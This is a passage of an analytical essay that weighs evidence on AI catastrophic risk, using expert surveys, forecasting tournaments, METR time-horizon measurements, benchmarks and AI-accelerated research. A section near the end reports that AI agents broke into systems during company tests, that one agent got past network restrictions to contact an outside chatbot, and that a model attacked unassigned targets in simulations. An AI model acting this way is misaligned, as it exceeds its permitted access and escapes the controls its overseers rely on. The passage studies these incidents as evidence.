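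No single danger stands out when experts can name several. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each picked the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8 percent of them, the concentration of power by 23.5 percent, and disinformation by 22.1 percent. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 percent, so even the most common choice received only about twice that. The top ranking of weapons and cyberattacks gives some support to people who worry mostly about misuse.

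### Researchers in industry and in universities

Comparisons so far do not show that researchers in industry report more fear of AI than researchers in universities, as they probably would if the fear were mainly a way to sell products or influence laws. When AI Impacts looked at the two groups separately in 2023, the median estimate was at least 5 percent in both.

A smaller survey found slightly more skepticism in industry than in academia. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents rated statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI received an average rating of 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among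 academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers.

Judging by the averages Severin Field published, these groups were tiny, with about 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers. The 0.3-point gap between the industry group and several dozen academics could easily be chance. The gap between the safety researchers and everyone else is too large to dismiss as chance, and it fits the self-selection described earlier.

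"Industry" also covers many companies besides the ones at issue. A machine learning engineer at a bank or a car maker has no obvious reason to exaggerate the power of Claude. The paper on the 2024 survey says its sample probably contains too few people from frontier developers, because these companies have been publishing less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. So the comparison is good evidence that a job in industry does not generally make researchers more alarmed, but weak evidence about Anthropic's shareholders. Testing whether owning shares makes people more alarmed would require putting the same anonymous questions to employees of frontier developers and comparing those who own many shares with those who own few.

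Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. About a quarter of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at least that high. The comparison is rough because his phrase may cover other outcomes too, but his estimate is similar to what many researchers without his interests believe.

Industry leaders differ from other experts much more on how soon advanced AI will arrive than on how dangerous it is. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarizing an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote that industry leaders expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel expected it to take longer. The 2042 date in AI Impacts' survey is also much later than the leaders' dates. Critics who suspect executives of exaggerating for investors therefore have a stronger case against the executives'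 timelines than against their fears, though the timelines could still be right.

### Who answers, and how the question affects the answer

About nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not take part. If worried people were more likely to reply, the results would overstate the worry. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to answer as the others, the 51 percent among respondents would correspond to 34 percent of everyone invited. If they were three times as likely, it would be 26 percent. A strong bias could therefore turn the majority into a minority, but about a quarter of the field would still see a considerable risk.

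AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias was much smaller than that, mostly from its 2023 survey. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but no risks. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also offered payment to attract people with no special interest in the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of that survey by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate cannot have changed the results much.

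The best evidence on whether fear of extinction skewed the survey's results comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Such fear can hardly have motivated them to take the survey, yet their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for all respondents.

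Skeptics can also cite this result, because if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as people who have, the answer may not reflect much knowledge. AI Impacts replies that those who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so reflection at least did not remove the worry. But people who find the danger absurd may stop thinking about it early, and would then count among those who had given it little thought.

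Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main professional societies, thinks the problem is the wording of the questions. AI Impacts invited him to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He believes that asking for the probability of extinction already suggests that extinction is a serious possibility. His refusal is also a small example of the bias just discussed, since it removed one skeptic from the sample. AI Impacts later let people who declined say why, but only twelve did, and two of them included reasons like his.

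AI Impacts says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. It also asked about extinction in several ways and got medians of 5 or 10 percent each time. Small changes in wording therefore made little difference, but every version asked for a percentage, so the results don't show whether a different answer format would matter.

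The format of a question can greatly change the answer. In a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

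AI Impacts doubts that its respondents mean such tiny numbers. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good reason to doubt that people simply round up. But the examples of rare events may have lowered the estimates, and a box for percentages may raise them. If so, many people have no firm estimate for either format to measure. Running the experiment on AI researchers would help, because they are more used to working with probabilities than the public is.

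The people who run these surveys have opinions of their own. AI Impacts has published articles arguing that AI threatens humanity, and O'Donovan's team set out to test whether the most outspoken people were representative. Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please a particular donor. Both teams published their main questions, so critics like Dietterich can judge the wording whatever the teams' motives.

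### Dates that contradict each other

The predictions about timing are less consistent than those about risk. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do every *occupation*. The answers in 2024 were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart.

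The reason for the large gap is unclear. Respondents who read about "tasks" may imagine short, well-defined pieces of work, while those who read about "occupations" may imagine a surgeon or a judge and think of everything else the job involves. The question format also matters. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the probability would reach 50 percent, and others for the probability by a given year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing the whole range of responses. Quoting 2042 alone makes researchers sound more confident and more alarmed than they are.

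The answers have been inconsistent from the beginning, so the direction of change is more informative than any single date. In 2016 respondents expected human-level AI in 45 years, and in 2024 they expected it in 18. The largest revision, of twelve years, came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. A group that changes its forecast so much after one product does not have a stable theory of progress, but its forecasts have repeatedly moved in the same direction.

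Many researchers also doubt that current methods are enough to produce AGI. In a survey of 475 people for a panel that AAAI's president convened in 2025, 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Only 27 percent of Field's respondents agreed that existing methods could. These answers support Yann LeCun's and Gary Marcus's views on methods more than their views on danger, because a researcher can think another breakthrough is necessary and still expect it soon.

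### Forecasters and their record

Knowing how to build AI does not necessarily make researchers good at predicting its effects on the world. A chemist who develops a new plastic may not know how much of it will end up in the ocean. Skeptics therefore often prefer the predictions of *superforecasters*, people of any profession who have been unusually accurate at predicting political and economic events.

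Superforecasters have tended to see much less danger. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median superforecaster put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. The median for AI specialists was 3 percent. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, but the two groups' estimates hardly moved closer together. These numbers are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 10 percent, because the tournament question covered only literal extinction by 2100. But the specialists and superforecasters answered the same question, so the gap between their estimates reflects a real disagreement.

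The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be checked within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. They did badly on the tournament's AI questions that have since been settled. They gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This one result is weak evidence, since an event with a probability of 2.3 percent should happen about once in 43 cases. But both groups also underestimated AI progress on other tests, and the Institute warned in 2026 that the median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating it.

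Forecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. A forecaster who thinks very capable systems will be safe has no reason to worry more if they arrive early. But one who considered extinction by 2100 unlikely mainly because she expected slow progress should now raise her estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts and compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it comes before 2100. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical.

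Superforecasters also predicted faster progress than experts on a nearer-term question. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. So superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than experts do.

Their shorter forecasts may soon look too cautious again. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent success took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies doubling roughly every seven months. On May 8, before the survey closed, the research organization METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to these measurements. People who had already answered could not take that result into account.

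In late spring the Institute also asked the panel for the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, treats this panel as the best available attempt at an answer. The article concludes that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably will not, but that the odds are still disturbingly high.

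Forecasters disagree partly because they count different things as AI risk. Some believe that AI will be involved in almost everything, so they attribute a large share of all catastrophic risk to it. Others treat dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war as separate, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains. If a terrorist asked a chatbot for help with one step in making a virus, the two groups might classify the resulting deaths differently. Their risk estimates could then differ widely even if they expected much the same future.

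The median expert and the median superforecaster also gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American order of June 12 against Mythos and Fable, which came shortly after the survey closed, did not count because the models were already on sale.

Results of this kind are easy to misread. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would later say that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched the situation in 2030, and their average answer was 23 percent. Wladawsky-Berger reported this as the average expert seeing a 23 percent chance of the scenario. But an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, and thinks 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that everyone will call it rapid.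 After a critic pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report.

The panel's forecasts also varied widely around the averages. The most optimistic quarter of the experts thought that AI-discovered drugs would make up half the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the most cautious quarter thought they would make up a tenth.

### Why experts disagree

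Field tried to find out which beliefs lie behind these differences and noticed that certain answers tended to go together. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own usually also believed that others overstate the catastrophic risks and that people can always switch off a badly behaved system. Another group expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and considered safety research urgent. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent".

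His respondents were divided on almost every step of the argument that AI is dangerous. Thirty-five percent agreed that people could always turn off AI systems that behave badly, and 51 percent expected self-preservation to emerge. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. But 77 percent thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including at least a fifth who also said that people generally overstate those risks. This last group probably thinks the warnings go too far but still wants someone to work on the problem.

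In Field's survey, the least worried people were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence, Nick Bostrom's argument about power-seeking, or had heard only the name. (Field writes in his summary that just 21 percent had heard of it, which is hard to reconcile with his table.) Only a third were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem, which Hubinger studies.

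Field concludes that explaining these ideas better should come first. That would help if ignorance causes skepticism, but skepticism could instead cause the ignorance, because a researcher who finds the subject silly will not read about it. Similarly, most people who know the technical terms of astrology believe in it, but that is not evidence that astrology is true. The safety researchers in Field's sample, in turn, knew somewhat less about the machine learning methods on his list.

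Researchers would have to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of skeptics, then survey everyone again some months later, to separate these explanations. Field tried something similar by giving each participant one of four short texts to read, but a short text is a weak substitute for a course. He also recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship program he belonged to. His study had 111 respondents and a response rate of 10 percent, so it can suggest explanations better than it can confirm them.

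### After the summer of 2026

All the large surveys of researchers predate the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed, and only small ones have appeared since. Between October 1 and 9, 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop it. If both articles describe the same survey, the gap between the two figures would be the people who wanted a complete stop.

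Unlike AI Impacts, Cybernews also asked about the near future. Thirty percent of respondents found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33 percent somewhat plausible, and 8 percent not plausible at all. This is the most direct evidence so far that researchers outside AI companies take an imminent threat seriously. But people can call an outcome plausible even when they consider it quite unlikely. Almost half of the respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

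Respondents disagreed even about whether AGI already exists. Twenty-two percent thought it had arrived and 24 percent expected it within two years, but 52 percent said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts that autumn how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the probability between 60 and 80 percent, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group declined to give a number because they believed far too little is known. A median leaves out people who give no number, so it can make a field look more certain than it is.

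## The argument from the growth of AI capabilities

Another argument for the danger uses test results and doesn't rely on anyone's opinion or sincerity. It starts with how fast AI systems are improving and ends with a catastrophe, and it works only if every step in the table is true. Most skeptics accept some of these steps and reject others.

| Step | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| AI systems are improving fast on tests | Hardly anyone, although critics find faults in particular tests |
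| The improvement will continue at a similar pace | David Thorstad, who expects diminishing returns, and Yann LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end |
| The tests reflect an ability to do real work | Marcus, who points to basic failures, and people who study how AI performs inside companies |
| Systems with this ability could cause a catastrophe | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reply that capability is not power |
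| Safeguards will not keep up | Steven Pinker and others, who expect people to refuse to build dangerous systems or to switch them off |

People who disagree only moderately about each step can differ tenfold about how likely the danger is. Someone who thinks each of the five steps is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should consider the whole argument about 33 percent likely, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33. Someone who thinks each step is 50 percent likely should consider it about 3 percent likely.

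### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence of fast improvement is a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". It shows the *time horizon* of successive models, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon at 50 percent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

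METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here *p* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and β describes how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

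A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the model usually finishes them much sooner. Its success rate also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so its failures were partly predictable.

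### From five hours to a working month

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

H(t) = H0 × 2^((t − t0)/d)

where H0 is the horizon at a starting date t0, and d is the doubling time. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. A working month of 167 hours is 10,020 minutes, or about 31 times as long, so the horizon would reach it after about five doublings. The date depends on which models METR uses to calculate the doubling time.

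| Models used | Doubling time | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |

The starting value is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which at the fastest pace puts the date anywhere from October 2026 to May 2027. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical mistake whose correction had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it delays the date by only about one month at the fastest pace and two at the slowest.

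The tasks are a bigger problem. METR had only about 230 in March, and none took more than 30 hours. In January it had timed people on just 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks, but only 7 hours and 11 minutes on those METR had kept private. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects the gap mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result.

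Failing easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on those tasks made the fit flatter, so the curve stayed above 50 percent up to longer task lengths.

Completing a month-long task half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. At 80 percent success, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of a little over one hour, roughly a tenth of its horizon at 50 percent. If that ratio persisted, the 80 percent horizon would reach a working month more than three doublings after the 50 percent horizon did.

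By May the tasks were too short for the models, and METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published a version of the test with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

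This allows only a rough check of the January trends, because METR changed the tasks and the figure is secondhand. If the horizon had doubled every 89 days from Opus 4.5, it would have reached about 48 hours when OpenAI released Astra in early September. Doubling every 196 days would have brought it to about 15 hours. A working week, about 40 hours, is much closer to the faster trend. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would reach a working month around April 2027.

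The trend could still slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Once that share is large, they can't keep increasing it so fast. The slowdown had not arrived by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still growth of about tenfold a year, the same pace the post described.

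### An index and three famous benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch puts the recent pace at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

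Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, each doubling of the 80 percent time horizon has corresponded to a gain of about five points on the index. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days, and 16.4 points a year would mean one about every 111 days. The index and the time horizons therefore agree fairly well, but this is not fully independent confirmation because the conversion comes from METR's own results. An index can also rank models correctly without showing how much better one is than another, since ten points near the top may represent more or less progress than ten points near the bottom.

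Some tests went from nearly impossible for AI models to nearly solved within months. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. When the test was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 percent. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9 percent with software that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both results came out on the same day, so headlines about Astra's score could differ by 37 points depending on which test set-up they used.

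The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch corrected the test between those dates, after errors turned up in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The two scores therefore come from slightly different sets of problems, but the improvement is much too large for the corrections to explain.

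SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, has worse faults. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look less capable than they are. It also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores.

### Whether the tests reflect real work

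METR itself gives reasons not to read its chart as a forecast of automation. Its tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. The professionals it pays are also new to each problem, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, said that capabilities were clearly growing fast "in some sense", but that the connection to real-world impact was unclear. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth in areas beyond software, such as self-driving and using a computer, though mostly from weaker data. The horizons themselves differed greatly between areas.

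METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results fit how developers train models, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

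The strongest evidence against extrapolating METR's chart comes from work inside the companies. Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates derived from the capability index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

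If the gap stayed the same size, it would delay the predicted capabilities by only about a year and a half, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at the recent pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* contains evidence for both sides. Between March and October, agents' estimated success on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. On two-to-four-hour tasks, it doubled to 46 percent. That is fast progress, but based on METR's chart, one would expect about 50 percent success on week-long tasks. Success also varied by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some of the code that runs finished models. As noted in the iXBT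 article, employees may also have given the agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI could rule this out by giving every new model the same sample of old research tasks.

The newest models show a similar imbalance. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that the model has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI still had work to do to make the models nice to work with.

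AI's economic effects have been modest compared with its test scores. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching increase in downloads. McKinsey found in August that the share of companies reporting any effect on profit had stayed at 37 percent, although more large companies were using agents widely. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer to look at market indicators. These indicators are good evidence about the economy but not about attackers, who can skip the slow process of adoption.

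### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Until autumn 2026, skeptics could say that nobody outside the AI companies had found that AI was greatly speeding up AI research. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company studying internal data and interviewing staff.

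METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the capability index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration was due to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

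The estimate has several weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own warnings that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. When METR included every developer's models, progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. So there is now serious evidence of a doubling at one company, but not of a sustained doubling across the industry.

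Anthropic's employees described a much larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict a doubling. If AI made 55 percent of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go about twice as fast.

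METR also saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, though it was not confident and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That timeline requires the remaining human work to become as easy to automate as the rest, and METR's finding that models design useless evaluations is a reason to doubt that it will.

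### Who does the measuring

The motive argument applies directly to figures that companies publish about their own products, such as OpenAI's success rates or the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. But the likely direction of the bias isn't obvious. A company would hardly advertise a 25 percent success rate to impress investors, but it might do so to calm legislators. Naam, a skeptic of the forecasts, bases his case largely on OpenAI's figures and criticizes Anthropic for publishing less.

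METR, Epoch and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute do not sell AI models. The Institute is part of the British government, though it relies on companies for access to unreleased models. Epoch has a closer tie to OpenAI, which paid for much of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to many of its problems and answers. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that Epoch takes its time horizons directly from METR, so the trend on both websites comes from a single measurement.

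METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but used free access to its models. It also depends on companies' cooperation. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, its confidence in the results rested partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Six METR employees are to receive "employee-like" access to Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company it relies on in this way. The field is also small. For example, Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board.

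In its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This concern is reasonable for someone who fears a race. It is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares, and investors might welcome the headline finding.

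METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out the second finding.

Outsiders can repeat tests of public models, but the forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, argues that the acceleration is visible only in data that includes unreleased models. If he is right, the most alarming evidence is the hardest for outsiders to check. Cotra herself said the debate urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

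### What the incidents of 2026 add

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are useful evidence about whether capable systems could cause a catastrophe, because they involved real targets. They show that agents can find and use weaknesses without a human attacker planning each step, but the harm was small, so they don't show that agents can cause catastrophic damage.

The incidents are stronger evidence that safeguards lag, because they took place during the companies' own tests and training, where people should have had the most control. OpenAI strengthened its controls after July, yet in September another agent got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. As long as the failures stay small, a skeptic can fairly reply that OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work, and that people learn from small failures how to prevent large ones.

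A growing number of incidents would not prove that agents are becoming less obedient. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's researchers increased their daily use of agent time 11-fold. If the risk per hour of agent work stayed the same, the number of incidents would also rise 11-fold.

A controlled test avoids this problem by comparing models in the same situation. The UK AI Security Institute put a prerelease version of GPT-6 Astra into a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model may have been more willing to attack or just better at completing attacks. In either case, greater capability did not bring better behavior. Because the safeguards were off, the test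 did not measure how often they would have stopped the attacks.

### Predictions that have come due

Marcus quotes the essayist Casey Mock, who wrote that the predictions of people who fear AI catastrophe had been wrong "nearly without exception". Most forecasts of catastrophe are for dates that have not yet arrived, but the dates for some forecasts of capability have passed. The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the easiest to check because it included numbers. A LessWrong discussion in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared two of those numbers with early results, and Naam compares others.

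| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: four-hour tasks at 80 percent success by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025; about four hours in early 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025 | About 75 percent that month |
| *AI 2027*: tasks that take people months by late 2026 | About a working week, and only at 50 percent success |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90 percent of code within three to six months | In May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its own code at over 80 percent |
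| Median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026: 3.4-hour tasks at 80 percent success by the end of the year | About four hours, in a result METR published in May |

The alarmed forecasters' predictions in the table were all too early, but sometimes only by months. One commenter saw GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against *AI 2027* and couldn't see how any model would reach four hours that year. None did, but Anthropic's Mythos reached four hours a few months later. Faulty test problems may also partly explain the SWE-bench miss. The faulty problems that OpenAI found make up about 16 percent of the full set, so a model that failed all of them could not have scored more than 84 percent.

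thezvi considers METR's finding of a doubling in the speed of AI research to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mock's "nearly without exception" is therefore too harsh about capabilities, even if the scenario's longest time horizons now look far too high.

Skeptics have also misjudged AI progress. In summer 2025 Marcus wrote that the debate about AGI risk becomes relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists, and he saw no evidence of that outside menial work such as autocompleting code. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the only problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier that no AI had yet solved. In November, thezvi's *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had shortened the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm the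 result, it would be more than menial work. But computers can check answers more completely in mathematics than in any other field, so the result is weak evidence about AI's abilities in sciences that depend on slow experiments.

The newest forecasts are more alarming and predict danger sooner. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as saying in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier even among people who fear extinction, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years.

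Reaching May 2027 without a disaster would hardly refute Christiano. Suppose a listener is undecided between his view, taken as a 10 percent chance of disaster, and the view that the chance is practically zero. After six months without a disaster, her confidence in his view should fall only from 50 to 47 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is easier to test. He now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, so he will have been wrong if, at the end of that year, people are still doing much of the work of AI research and progress is no faster than in 2026.
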